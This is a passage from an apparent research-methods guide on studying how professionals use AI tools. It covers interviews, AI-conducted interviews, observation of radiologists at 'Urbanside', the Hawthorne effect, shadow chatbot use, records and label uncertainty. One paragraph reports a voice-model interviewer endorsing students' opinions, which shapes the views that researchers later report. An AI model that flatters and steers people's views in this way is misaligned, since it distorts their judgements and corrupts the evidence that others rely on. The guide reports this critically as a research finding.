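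Tutar and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to recommend sample sizes from ten ratings of a study, including its scope and the researcher's competence. The best versions explained about 85 per cent of the variation in test examples. This shows that the model could reproduce the pattern in those examples, but not that the number of interviews it recommended would be enough to answer a particular question.

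### Talk and behaviour

In *Talk Is Cheap* (2014), the sociologists Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan argue that what people say is often a poor predictor of what they do. They use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring how people behave in a situation from what they say about it elsewhere. They think interviews produce accounts that are too individualistic and too far removed from lived experience. For example, a caseworker may tell an interviewer that she weighs each family's circumstances by herself, though her decisions may also depend on who else is in the room and how many referrals are waiting. Jerolmack and Khan therefore favour ethnography, in which the researcher observes people in the situations where they act.

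Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, reply that whether attitudes match behaviour is too narrow a test, and would rather ask what each method is best suited for. They argue that interviews can reveal how institutions, social categories and status hierarchies organise people's experience. *Interviews and Inference* (Tavory, 2020) summarises the replies as arguing that talk is also a kind of action, and that people's stories are essential to understanding how they see themselves.

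The study of Main Finance supports both sides. An observer watching two consultants enter the same data could not have seen that one felt demoted and the other promoted, so what the consultants said was the right evidence for how they felt. But when consultants say they advise complicated customers better than their newer colleagues do, they are making a claim about behaviour, and they have an obvious interest in believing it. The two sides disagree mainly about how often researchers confuse claims about feelings with claims about behaviour.

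A reader can check whether a study confuses what people say with what they do by comparing its conclusions with its evidence. For *Machine Learning Based Decision-Making*, Li, Namvar and colleagues (2024) interviewed 31 machine-learning experts and users of their models, and derived a model of the steps from recognising a use for machine learning to acting on its results. The interviews are good evidence of how these people make sense of that process, but a researcher would have to watch them work to find out whether they follow the steps in that order. Asking about a particular file makes interviewees' accounts more likely to match their behaviour, because vague claims are harder to sustain with the record open, but the two can still differ.

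The problem is just as serious in studies of current AI tools. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes 98 interview records collected at a software company between July and September 2026, nearly all from eleven teams. Interviewees rated how often they used AI from 0 to 5. On the form that ten of the teams used, 36 of 65 people gave a 4 or 5, with the share ranging from one in five to five in seven across teams. In the eleventh team, 31 of 33 people did.

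The eleventh team's answers don't show that it had embraced AI, because its form had different labels. A 5 meant "Most working days" for the other ten teams and "More times / Days" for this one. On both forms 0 meant "Rarely", so neither had an option for someone who never used AI. Nobody checked the answers against records of use. The interviewer worked for the company, which had commissioned the study.

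The question about company policy was also flawed, because it gave people no way to admit to knowing the policy and ignoring it. Fifty-nine of the 65 people said that they didn't know of any policy on AI and data, or were unclear about its details, and the only other option was "Yes, and follows it". Verì sets out these limits and does not claim to have measured behaviour. The interviewer also asked about a recent concrete task, but paraphrased some answers and made no recordings, so these accounts were of little use for correcting the ratings.

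Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, compared interviews about AI use with records of conversations with Claude. Of 1,250 professionals interviewed, 65 per cent described AI's main role as helping them with a task, and 35 per cent as doing the task for them. In an earlier analysis of Claude conversations, AI helped with 47 per cent of tasks and did 49 per cent for the user. People may exaggerate how much they contribute, but a mismatch with records doesn't prove that interviewees were wrong. In this case, the interviews counted people while the records counted tasks, the two samples differed, and users may rework Claude's output after the conversation ends.

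### When a language model asks the questions

Claude conducted Anthropic's 1,250 interviews, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes. In 2023, the economists Chopra and Haaland had presented 395 AI-assisted interviews as a way to study many people in depth. By March 2026, Anthropic had used its AI interviewer to collect responses from nearly 81,000 people in 70 languages, which human interviewers could hardly have done.

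Guven and colleagues compared AI and human interviewers by randomly assigning university students to a typed interview with either a language model or one of two trained but non-expert people. They analysed 41 interviews. The AI took about three seconds to produce a question and the human interviewers took about 39, so the AI asked an average of 31 questions per interview and the humans asked 14. Students typed 65 per cent more text in total for the AI. Individual answers to the AI were shorter, but that difference was not statistically significant.

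Longer transcripts are not necessarily deeper. Two coders rated how specific the students' answers were on a five-point scale. Answers to the AI averaged 3.6 and answers to the human interviewers averaged 3.8. The difference could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, and none of the 21 interviewed by a person did. The comparison was also unfair to both sides. The human interviewers had to type, so they lost tone and expression, and the AI was a small model with about seven billion parameters, far weaker than the best available in late 2026.

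In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a 2025 voice model an outline and short instructions, and had it interview 15 students about their use of AI. The model asked for an example or more detail about something the student had said in only 4.9 per cent of its turns. It was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 29 per cent of its turns with a question had at least two, and students often answered only the first. It also endorsed opinions, telling one student that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes". A newer model or tighter controls might correct much of this. But an interviewer who agrees with a loan officer's half-formed view of a scoring model helps create the opinion that the researcher later reports.

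Follow-up questions may influence people even when they work well. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment with 2,243 American adults in which a chatbot that asked up to three follow-ups drew out more information than a standard survey.

The evidence is mixed on whether people are more candid with a chatbot interviewer. Five of Zhang and colleagues' 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. Another said there was less need to go into detail without a human listener. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, participants overshared in chatbot interviews on a sensitive topic, and letting them edit the transcript with AI help reduced the personal information they revealed. A loan officer who would admit to falsifying data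 only to a machine would have good reason to want to edit her transcript, since the bank might be able to identify her from the story.

The savings from AI interviewing are harder to establish than they seem. Guven and colleagues' AI collected 48 per cent more text per minute, but they had to discard its first four interviews because it repeated questions and, in one case, produced long irrelevant passages. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66 interviews that participants completed alone with a customised version of ChatGPT. About 91 per cent rated the experience positively, but the researchers did not count people who gave up. More than a quarter complained of generic questions, and almost as many of a lack of depth. The researchers also did not measure how much of their own time they saved. Participants submitted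 the AI's summary instead of a transcript, so nobody could check what it had left out.

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, argue that AI interviewers lack a more basic practice called reflexivity, in which interviewers reflect on how their own background affects what people tell them and report it. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk about debt more easily to a person with a similar past. Cotter and colleagues also say that an AI interviewer merely carries out tasks within fixed instructions. This is less convincing, because current models do adapt their questions to the answers. Their point about reflexivity is stronger, because researchers can examine their own choice of model and instructions but cannot easily know how the model's training affected the conversation.

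A researcher who delegates the interviews also loses a chance to learn. Someone who hears a caseworker say "history score" for the first time can ask to see one, change the next day's questions and look for a team that doesn't use the phrase. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests using them where follow-up questions are not pivotal. When a caseworker talks through a difficult file, most of what the researcher learns comes from follow-up questions. An AI interviewer is better suited to asking officers in 200 branches whether they have recently disagreed with a score, so that the researcher can decide which branches to visit.

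Participants may also take the use of an AI interviewer as a sign that the researcher has no time for them. One student in Zhang and colleagues' study said that an AI interview suggested the company "didn't have time to sit down". Staff who already resent a model for taking over their decisions could easily see a researcher's use of AI the same way. An AI interviewer also needs a way to alert a person quickly, at any hour, if a caseworker tells it that a child is in danger.

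## Observing decisions as they are made

People seldom notice the order and timing of what they do, but these can determine how much influence a model has over them. A caseworker may sincerely tell an interviewer that she makes up her mind about a family before opening the risk score, and an observer can see whether she does. But observation is slow and intrusive, and some evaluations use it sparingly. In the NHS study of chest tools, for example, Ramsay and colleagues planned to observe meetings, so they would learn how radiologists respond to a mark on a scan mainly from what radiologists say.

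### What to write down

For each decision, the observer should record the person's initial judgement, the model output and when it appeared, what the person did and said next, the final decision and the time taken. The initial judgement is the easiest to miss. Without it, a final decision that matches the output could mean that the person agreed all along or deferred to the model.

Some people think aloud, especially if they are training someone. The observer can ask others for a provisional answer before the software shows its output, but giving an answer aloud may make them slower to change their minds. If the output appears as soon as the file opens, there may be no unassisted judgement to record, and the observer should state this in the notes.

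Fix, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Direct observation methods*, advise observers to jot brief notes during the event and write them up immediately afterwards, because people who wait tend to fill gaps in their memory with things that didn't happen. They also advise separating description from interpretation and giving reasons for each interpretation. Fix puts her interpretations in brackets. The invented note below, from the child-protection agency where scores of 16 or more call for an investigation, has a separate column for interpretations.

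| Time | What the observer saw and heard | What the observer inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 10.42 | The caseworker opens a referral about a five-year-old who has missed two weeks of school. The score panel is closed. She reads the summary and says, "Flu, probably. I'd close that." | Her initial judgement is to close the referral. |
| 10.44 | She opens the score panel, which shows 17. She says, "Oh," and reads the list of earlier referrals for about a minute. | The score surprised her. She may be looking for the reason for it, or for grounds to override it. |
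| 10.46 | She rings the school. Afterwards she tells a colleague that nobody there has reached the mother since Monday. | Nothing yet. |
| 10.51 | She selects "investigate". | The call may have mattered more than the score, but would she have rung without it? Ask her at lunch. |

The agency's log would show a score of 17 followed by an investigation, as if the caseworker had done what the model recommended. The note shows that she first meant to close the referral and that she made a phone call in between. It doesn't prove that the score changed her mind, so the observer still needs to ask her whether it did.

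An observer cannot record everything in an office in this much detail. *Series: Practical guidance to qualitative research* recommends first observing everything in a setting, then concentrating on certain situations, and finally observing only very specific matters. Fix and colleagues also distinguish continuous recording of an event from recording at set intervals, such as the first 15 minutes of every hour. Intervals let an observer cover more people and times of day, but an observer who left at 10.45 would have missed the phone call.

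Times are worth recording separately for each person, because an average may not describe any of them accurately. In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a small 2026 study, two radiologists looked for tumours in children's scans with and without an AI tool. One took about as long either way, while the other was slower with the tool and picked out fewer suspicious areas.

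### Three departments in one hospital

The best-known observational study of this kind is *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina began ten months of fieldwork in January 2019 at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists in three departments and took detailed notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. They also held 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work or short breaks, and read technical papers, regulatory filings and suppliers' documents.

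Each department had a tool for one kind of diagnosis: lung cancer, breast cancer or a child's bone age. Radiologists were supposed to form their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, so the observers could often hear an initial judgement before the result appeared. American rules prevented the approved tools from updating themselves during use, so they stayed the same throughout the study.

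In the chest department, radiologists searched CT scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. A nodule looks like a small white circle, and a scan can contain hundreds of similar circles that are normal tissue or bone. When a radiologist clicked an icon, the tool drew circles around the places it classified as nodules. Its results usually differed from the radiologist's, most often because it marked additional places, and it displayed no explanation.

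One radiologist, Dr T, had finished his own analysis when the tool marked three places he had not flagged. He was puzzled and went back to the scan to check each one. Radiologists in this department examined a marked place by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and looking at the patient's older scans. Dr T rejected one mark and accepted the other two, so his final diagnosis included two nodules he would otherwise have left out.

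Lebovitz and colleagues call this kind of checking "AI interrogation practices", meaning what experts do to relate the tool's claims to their own. The name is slightly misleading because Dr T examined the scan rather than the tool. He could decide whether a mark was right without learning why the tool had made it.

The breast radiologists each assessed over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on the average case. Their tool put stars, triangles and plus signs on mammograms (breast X-rays). One radiologist couldn't see why it had marked some flecks of calcium but not others that looked identical. Another said, "I blow so many things off," and the group usually dismissed the marks after a glance.

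Bone-age assessments help doctors decide whether to give growth hormone to a child who is developing slowly. The radiologist compares an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The tool gave its answers in years and months, a precision that the radiologists could neither match nor explain. Its answer was close to theirs in only about a third of cases. Dr D, for instance, estimated one boy's bone age at between eight and nine, while the tool estimated nearly ten. She went back to the X-ray and the textbook to find out why the estimates differed, saw nothing new and kept her original one.

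Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest radiologists' use of the tool engaged augmentation, because they combined its results with their own knowledge. They call the pattern in the other two departments unengaged and argue that it is close to automation. That would be true if the radiologists had accepted every result, but those in the breast and bone-age departments mostly ignored the tools. They still made the decisions themselves and had an extra step to complete.

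### Why only the lung radiologists?

Lebovitz and colleagues had good reason to look for the answer in what the radiologists did, because neither the tools nor the radiologists' circumstances and attitudes could easily explain the difference. All three tools used neural networks, had published evidence of high performance and did not explain their results. The radiologists worked for the same hospital, had similarly positive attitudes to new technology and were equally frustrated by the lack of explanation. After coding their notes, the researchers mapped each type of diagnosis step by step and found sustained checking only in the department that regularly used the results.

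They also watched Dr V when the lung tool failed. She messaged a technician, rang when nobody replied, and worked on another case while she waited. When she learned that the tool was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without it. This is stronger evidence that she valued the tool than praise in an interview would have been.

But the departments differed in several other ways.

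| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images available | CT scans in thin slices, with adjustable contrast and several views | Four flat and four three-dimensional images, sometimes with ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand |
| Workload | Heavy | Over 100 patients a day | Seven or eight assessments among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
| Main difficulty | Finding every nodule | Deciding whether an abnormality is malignant | Little difficulty |
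| Tool's output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes on suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| Usual response | Check the marks and use some of them | Glance at the marks and dismiss them | Look again and keep the original estimate |

The lung tool helped radiologists find abnormalities, which was the hardest part of their job. Breast radiologists worried more about whether an abnormality they had already found was cancer, and another mark on the image did little to settle that. CT scans also gave lung radiologists plenty to check a mark against, whereas Dr D could only look at the same X-ray again. The breast radiologists also had very little time for checking.

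Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that a tool's ability to reduce uncertainty, the time available and the richness of the images affect whether professionals interrogate results. If so, these conditions may influence how professionals use the tool by changing how much they check it, and telling breast radiologists to check more carefully might achieve little unless managers also gave them more time. Three departments are too few to separate the possible causes. Watching the same breast radiologists on unusually quiet days would better test the effect of time, because their tool and images would stay the same.

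It is also unclear what counts as interrogation. Dr D tried to find out why the tool disagreed with her, but the article treats this as an example of not interrogating it. If checking counts only when it succeeds, it is unsurprising that radiologists who checked used more of the results. Researchers need a measure of checking that doesn't depend on the final diagnosis, such as how long someone examined a marked area. Paalvast, Sevenster and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology AI Lab*, describe a laboratory that records radiologists' eye movements, heart rates and facial expressions as they use AI. Eye-tracking could provide this measure, although it can't show what a radiologist was thinking.

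An earlier conference paper from the same fieldwork, *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), describes the chest and breast departments as much alike. In both, the tool led radiologists to pause briefly and reconsider, but rarely to change a diagnosis meaningfully. The paper covers over 500 diagnoses, only about a third of which involved AI, so the difference reported in the 2022 article may have become clear in later observations. The 2022 article says that lung radiologists regularly changed their initial judgement after seeing the output, but it gives no figure. Reporting how often this happened in each department could have settled the matter.

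The earlier paper also shows more of the tool's influence in the bone-age department. In its account of the boy whose bone age the tool put at nearly ten, the radiologist adds, "Sometimes I change my mind after hearing what the machine says." The later article omits this remark. Another radiologist said she had reported ages in months as well as years "since the AI started doing it". The tool had changed how she worked, even though radiologists in her department corrected its figure in over 68 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases, a reader of the finished report could not tell whether the radiologist had agreed with the tool from the start or deferred to it.

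The researchers could not tell whether ignoring a tool harmed anyone, because they had no long-term records of patients' health. In one case, a breast radiologist had called a patient back for more images because of an area that the tool had not marked. Dr L, a colleague, read the new images and judged the area benign. Following the tool might have spared the patient a second visit, but nobody knew whether Dr L was right. Likewise, the two additional nodules in Dr T's lung case could have been early cancers or harmless spots that led to needless scans, so using a tool's results more often is not necessarily better for patients.

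### Radiology tools in 2026

Radiology has many more AI tools now than when Lebovitz was at Urbanside. By early 2026 the American regulator had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, around three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Some of these devices draft reports or alert radiologists to urgent images. But Paalvast and colleagues wrote in 2025 that few of the over 200 radiology applications approved by the European Union were widely used.

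Some newer tools also act earlier in the process. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, covers software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Radiologists could see its marks while reading a scan, and it could also help set the order in which they read scans. An observer who waited for a radiologist to click a button, as at Urbanside, would miss much of this tool's influence, so the notes would have to start when the scan joined the queue.

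Managers may now worry about radiologists who agree with a tool too often as well as those who dismiss it. Nina Kottler, a radiology company's chief medical AI officer, told Knowable Magazine that if radiologists accept 99 results in 100 from a tool that is only 95 per cent accurate, someone should talk to them. The acceptance rate is a useful warning, but someone would have to observe the radiologists at work to find out whether they had stopped looking carefully.

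### How watching people changes what they do

The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour that occurs because they know someone is observing them. The best measurements come from hand hygiene, where machines can count what staff do when nobody is watching. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, fitted an intensive care unit in Germany with dispensers that recorded every use. On ten mornings a student openly watched staff in two of the rooms. Staff disinfected their hands on 70 per cent of the occasions when the rules required it, compared with an estimated 53 per cent or so when nobody was watching. Use of the dispensers fell back as soon as the student left.

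The estimate is rough. Rahe and colleagues reduced the observed figure by 24 per cent, but they also report averages of 3.9 disinfections per patient per hour with the observer present and 2.6 on other days. Reducing the observed figure by that difference, a third, would give an estimate of about 47 per cent. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded rates of 80 to 85 per cent in the same unit over the years, so staff may behave even better in front of someone with authority.

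Researchers can't correct for the effect of observation on behaviour by subtracting a standard amount. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compared open with secret observation and found an average gap of 24 percentage points, but the gap varied by occupation and location. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, a review of research outside hospital wards, found an effect overall but no significant effect in randomised trials.

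The effect of being watched probably also depends on the task. Hospital staff know when they should disinfect their hands and can easily do it more often for an hour, but a radiologist can't become much better at recognising nodules in that time. Opening the AI tool every time is more like disinfecting one's hands. In the 2019 paper, a senior breast radiologist admits to sometimes skipping the tool when in a rush and calls this "probably not appropriate". The 2022 article reports that all the radiologists appeared to open the tools, but they may have done so more consistently with a researcher beside them. A record of their clicks on other days could show whether they did.

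Trainees also affect what an observer sees. The Urbanside researchers learned much about radiologists' reasoning by listening to them teach. But one junior radiologist in the chest department told Lebovitz that she would probably notice more when "taking my time, teaching medical students" than when trying to get through as many scans as possible. The cases explained most fully may therefore be unusually careful ones. An observer should note who else was in the room and spend time with radiologists working alone.

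The usual remedy is to stay long enough for people to get used to the observer. *Understanding the drivers of poor infection prevention control (IPC) practices*, a study of four Kenyan health facilities, reports that staff soon relaxed. The researchers also noted when someone seemed to be trying to please them, and asked about it later. Such moments are informative, because a caseworker who makes a point of opening the score when the observer sits down shows what she thinks the agency expects, even if she rarely opens it otherwise.

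Cameras may be less disruptive than human observers. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) combined nine studies and found that 15 per cent of participants said a camera had changed their behaviour. The evidence is weak because the studies varied greatly and relied on participants to notice and admit the change. A camera in a child-protection office would also record the details of families who had not consented.

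### Tired observers and memorable cases

Observers record less as they tire. *Validation of the Work Observation Method By Activity Timing (WOMBAT) method*, a study of intensive care staff, limited each session to 90 minutes because observers might not be able to record every task for longer than that. The researchers divided the sessions equally between days, nights and the two daily shift changes, and balanced them across midweek days, weekends, Mondays and Fridays. *Interruptions and multitasking in anaesthesia nursing*, a 2026 study, also used 90-minute sessions but held them only on weekdays between 7:00 and 16:00. Its results may not apply to nights, when fewer colleagues might be around to interrupt.

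Short sessions can miss work that people postpone. *How do we use the time?*, a study of psychiatric nurses, followed whole shifts because nurses may put off tasks such as paperwork until the end. Caseworkers might leave all their overrides until late afternoon, when the supervisor is free to countersign. Two observers can take turns to cover a full day without becoming exhausted, but they first need to compare notes on the same cases to check that they record things in the same way.

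Even an alert observer tends to write more about dramatic decisions than routine ones. An argument over a score might fill three pages, while the 20 referrals before it, in which the caseworker glanced at the number and carried on, share a single line. Someone reading the notes later could conclude that the team always disputed the model's scores. Observers can guard against this by recording the score and outcome of every decision in a session and choosing in advance which ones to describe fully, such as every fifth. They can still write up the argument, but should mark it as an extra case and leave it out of any count.

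Watching people work without a tool helps to show what the tool has changed. At Urbanside, the researchers observed diagnoses for which there was no AI, and cases where the tool had failed or the radiologist was working for another site without it. Lung and breast radiologists doubted themselves, checked old images and asked for more scans in these cases too. Without this comparison, the researchers could have mistaken ordinary caution for a reaction to the AI. A breakdown is an imperfect comparison, though, because people who rely on a tool may work differently when it fails than they did before they had it.

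### When the model is a private chat window

The radiologists at Urbanside all used tools that the hospital had bought, and an observer could see the results on their screens. Language models are harder to study because staff often use them without telling anyone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61 per cent of employees had avoided revealing that they used AI and 44 per cent admitted to using it in ways that broke their employer's rules. People interviewed for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure organisations, said that staff kept using public chatbots, mostly for writing and research, alongside the approved tools their employers provided.

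Suppose the caseworker asks a chatbot on her phone to summarise a family's file before she reads it. An observer a few metres away sees only that she is typing. If the summary leaves out a hospital visit, the omission may affect what the observer records as her initial judgement. The caseworker might then ask two more questions, copy half of one answer into her report and rewrite it. The observer can't fill in the notes as before, because the chatbot no longer gives a single output at one moment.

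Interviews can show that people use a chatbot, but they reveal little about what it contributes. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), researchers interviewed 36 people, 35 of whom used language models. Thirty-two used them for help with writing and 32 for summaries. These figures don't show whether anyone checked the summaries or what the summaries missed.

Alcaras and Ricci (2025), in *Configuration Work*, tried to observe people's use of language models more closely. They point out that each user gets different answers from a system that outsiders can't inspect, that people hide or play down their use, and that the technology keeps changing during a study. They therefore invited participants to meet regularly away from their workplaces, in what they call a studio. The first group was eight master's students in Paris who had done internships, research or consulting. Over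 seven months from September 2024, the students donated more than 600 conversations with language models, wrote 400 pages of notes and spent 30 hours discussing their use with the researchers.

From this material, the researchers learned things that an office visit would probably have missed. One student felt anxious before phone calls in English, her second language, so she asked ChatGPT for a short script, which she rarely used. She called this "silly work". An observer in the office would only have seen her pick up the phone. Other students had already described similar requests for reassurance in their private notes. The donated conversations also let the researchers check what participants said. Students who admitted to careless prompting had indeed written hasty, awkward prompts full of typing errors.

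But Alcaras and Ricci did not watch the students at work. Participants could choose which conversations to donate, and the researchers paid them, gave them accounts and set exercises such as trying the same prompt on several models. All of this may have changed how the students used the models. None of the tasks the students described resembled deciding whether a child was safe, and a caseworker would have far more to lose by handing over her conversations.

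A researcher at the child-protection agency could combine the two approaches. With permission from the agency and the caseworker, the researcher could sit with her for a morning, note when she used the chatbot, and go through the saved conversation with her that afternoon. They could compare the conversation with the file and the finished report to see what she had copied, changed or ignored. The researcher should keep the original answers and record which model produced them, since the same prompt may produce a different answer a month later.

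If the agency bans chatbots, then before the caseworker shows anyone her screen, she needs to know what the researcher would have to report. She may be pasting families' records into a public service, and the researcher can't promise to ignore that. Some caseworkers will refuse to show their screens, and they may well be the ones who rely on the chatbot most.

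## Tracing a model through records and development work

Before a caseworker opens a risk score, other people have decided what the model predicts, which past cases it learns from and where the cut-off lies. They may have made those choices years earlier at a supplier's office, out of sight of an observer at the agency. Records are often the best remaining evidence of them. Records can also cover far more decisions than an observer could.

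### What to ask for

A general request for "the documentation" may produce little more than a brochure, so it is better to name each kind of record.

| Record | What it can show | What it often leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Specification or contract | What the buyer asked for, what the model should predict and who may override it | Expectations that nobody wrote down |
| Validation report | Which data and labels the testers used, and how well the outputs matched them | How people use the outputs |
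| Meeting minutes | Who attended, what they decided and when | Arguments outside the meeting, and objections that the minute-taker toned down |
| Decision log | The output, the final decision and the time of each | The person's initial judgement and full reasons |
| Version history | When the model, its inputs or the cut-off changed | Whether staff noticed |
| Prompts and replies | What a user asked a language model and what it returned | What the user already thought, and what they did with the reply |

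People write these documents for particular purposes. A supplier's validation report helps to sell the product, and a caseworker may have to use their notes to justify a decision to a judge. The researcher should therefore note who wrote each document, when and for whom.

A language model's reply may depend on the visible conversation, hidden instructions from the employer or supplier, files the system retrieved, and the model's version and settings. The researcher needs records of all of these, along with any replies the user rejected before accepting one.

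Language models can help researchers search large archives. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child-welfare agency, using language models to compare caseworkers' notes with the goals in each family's service plan. The models could help signal whether a case was progressing, but they missed developments that only a trained social worker would recognise. A researcher could use such a model to find notes that mention a goal, but someone who knows the work should read the difficult ones.

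### Which version?

Allegheny County's family-risk score shows why a study has to state which version of a model staff were using. According to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), call screeners began using Version 1 in August 2016, and Version 2 replaced it in December 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists changes to the predicted outcomes, the information used, the surrounding policy and the modelling method. Screeners interviewed in 2017 and 2019 would therefore have been describing the output of different models, even though both groups would have called it "the score".

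The county's own documents describe the prediction in different ways. Version 1 combined two models, one predicting the chance that a child would be placed outside the home and the other the chance of another referral. The screen showed the highest score from either model for any child in the referral, so a score of 19 could mean that another referral was likely, rather than a removal. A later document from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the tool as estimating the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order a child's removal within two years. The department's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the prediction as the likelihood of "experiencing harm" within two years.

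The change of version explains some of these differences, but not the last one. Many children come to harm without a judge ordering their removal. The technical document is the better guide to what the model predicts, because the web page is for the general public and presumably simplifies, though the page is better evidence of what the county tells families.

A researcher should record the model's version, its dates of use and exactly what appeared on the screen. If a supplier hosts the model and won't say when it changes, the researcher can ask permission to run the same few dozen invented cases through it every month. Different scores for identical cases would reveal an unannounced update. With a language model, the researcher should run each case several times in each monthly test, because replies can vary even when nothing has changed.

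### Developers who wanted to do without experts

Files usually describe a finished model better than they describe the disagreements that shaped it. To see those disagreements, a researcher has to spend time with the developers. For *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman spent two years with developers who were building a machine-learning system to help a large international organisation hire people.

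The developers initially aimed to get experts in hiring "out the loop". This aim reflected a common claim about machine learning, that an algorithm can discover the truth from data and so produce better insights than experts do. But the system also had to be relevant to hiring, which the developers could not achieve without the experts. They alternated between excluding and including the experts' knowledge, and eventually developed a practice that combined it with machine learning.

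Van den Broek and colleagues explain the outcome as mutual learning. Working closely with the technology made both groups reflect on how they produced their own knowledge, which led the developers to keep revising what they included in the system.

This finding depended on the length of the study. Interviews in the first month would have recorded a plan to do without experts, and the final specification might have suggested that developers had intended the combination from the start. The study can't show that the combined system chose better employees, or that developers elsewhere would also come to depend on experts, who may not cooperate. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (2024) draws on four years of fieldwork at a fashion company and compares two AI projects to find out when developers can obtain expertise from people they have no authority over.

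*Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, describes the data behind a hiring model in more detail. They spent 726 hours observing at a European multinational, held 32 formal interviews and read company documents. More than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 trainee places. Applicants played computer games designed to measure their traits, and the software calculated how closely each person matched the company's top performers.

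The company had picked 40 top performers by their appraisal scores, so the model learned to find people who resembled employees the company already rated highly. A pilot also showed that assessors tended to choose extraverts, although the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR managers took this as proof of bias. They may have been right, but 40 people is a small group, and the traits that help someone in an established job could differ from those that help a trainee.

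The HR team had set a fixed score for rejecting applicants. After the launch, the HR team departed from that score, managers overruled the software's assessments, and the AI team blamed users for operating the software incorrectly. A researcher who had read the plans and left at the launch would have reported that the HR team applied the score consistently.

Longer fieldwork can also reveal slower changes. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2024) conclude in a later chapter, *Hiring algorithms*, that HR professionals may gain influence over managers who value AI outputs but lose opportunities to develop and use their own expertise. It also helps to follow the supplier and the customer together, as van den Broek (2022) did for three years in *Artificial Intelligence at Work*.

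### Labels that experts disagree about

A validation report compares a model's outputs with ground truth, which is often somebody's opinion. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) studied how 23 managers assessed five diagnostic tools at Urbanside, the hospital where Lebovitz observed radiologists. Most of the managers also practised radiology. Over 11 months the researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and carried out 22 interviews. They also read regulatory filings and more than 150 articles.

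The managers first looked at each tool's AUC (also called AUROC), where 1 is a perfect score. The developers reported impressive figures, including 0.989 for a tool that estimated children's bone age. Next the managers asked who had labelled the images, and trusted labels from experienced specialists more than those from novices. Then they tried the tools on the hospital's own cases, and all five disappointed them. One manager, looking at a tool's outline of a brain tumour, said, "The segmentation is atrocious!"

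While searching for an explanation, the managers started to doubt the labels, including their own. One manager said of a radiologist's reading, the usual standard, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!" Radiologists often disagree about the same image, and many never learn whether their diagnosis was right.

Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish know-what, the conclusion an expert reaches, from know-how, the practices the expert uses to reach it. A label contains only the conclusion. In ordinary work, radiologists compare new images with old ones, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. But in the study of one tool, radiologists read mammograms without seeing earlier images, because the developers wanted people and software to work from the same information. Such a test is little evidence of how the software compares with a radiologist who has the patient's whole file.

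*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), a study of skin conditions by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes two reasons why labels can be uncertain. A photograph may not contain enough information to identify the condition, and the experts who label it may make different judgements. If three of five dermatologists label a mole as cancer and developers keep only that majority label, the dataset will not show that the other two labelled it harmless. A researcher should therefore ask for the individual labels as well as the combined ones. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, write that benchmarks for language and vision models still typically ignore uncertainty in experts' answers.

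The hospital's own trials had the same weakness, and sometimes a worse one. The developers of the mammogram tool had used biopsy results as ground truth, while Urbanside relied mostly on one radiologist's judgement, so a poor result could mean that either the tool or the radiologist was wrong. The article also gives the developers' AUC figures but describes the hospital's results only in words, so readers can't tell how far the tools fell short of those figures. The article is good evidence of how managers came to question the labels, but much weaker evidence of the tools' accuracy.

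Despite doubts about the labels, the managers took three of the five tools further, including the one that had produced the atrocious outline. They did so because they thought so little of their existing way of measuring tumours that "almost anything would be an improvement". The prospects of the two breast cancer tools were less clear.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

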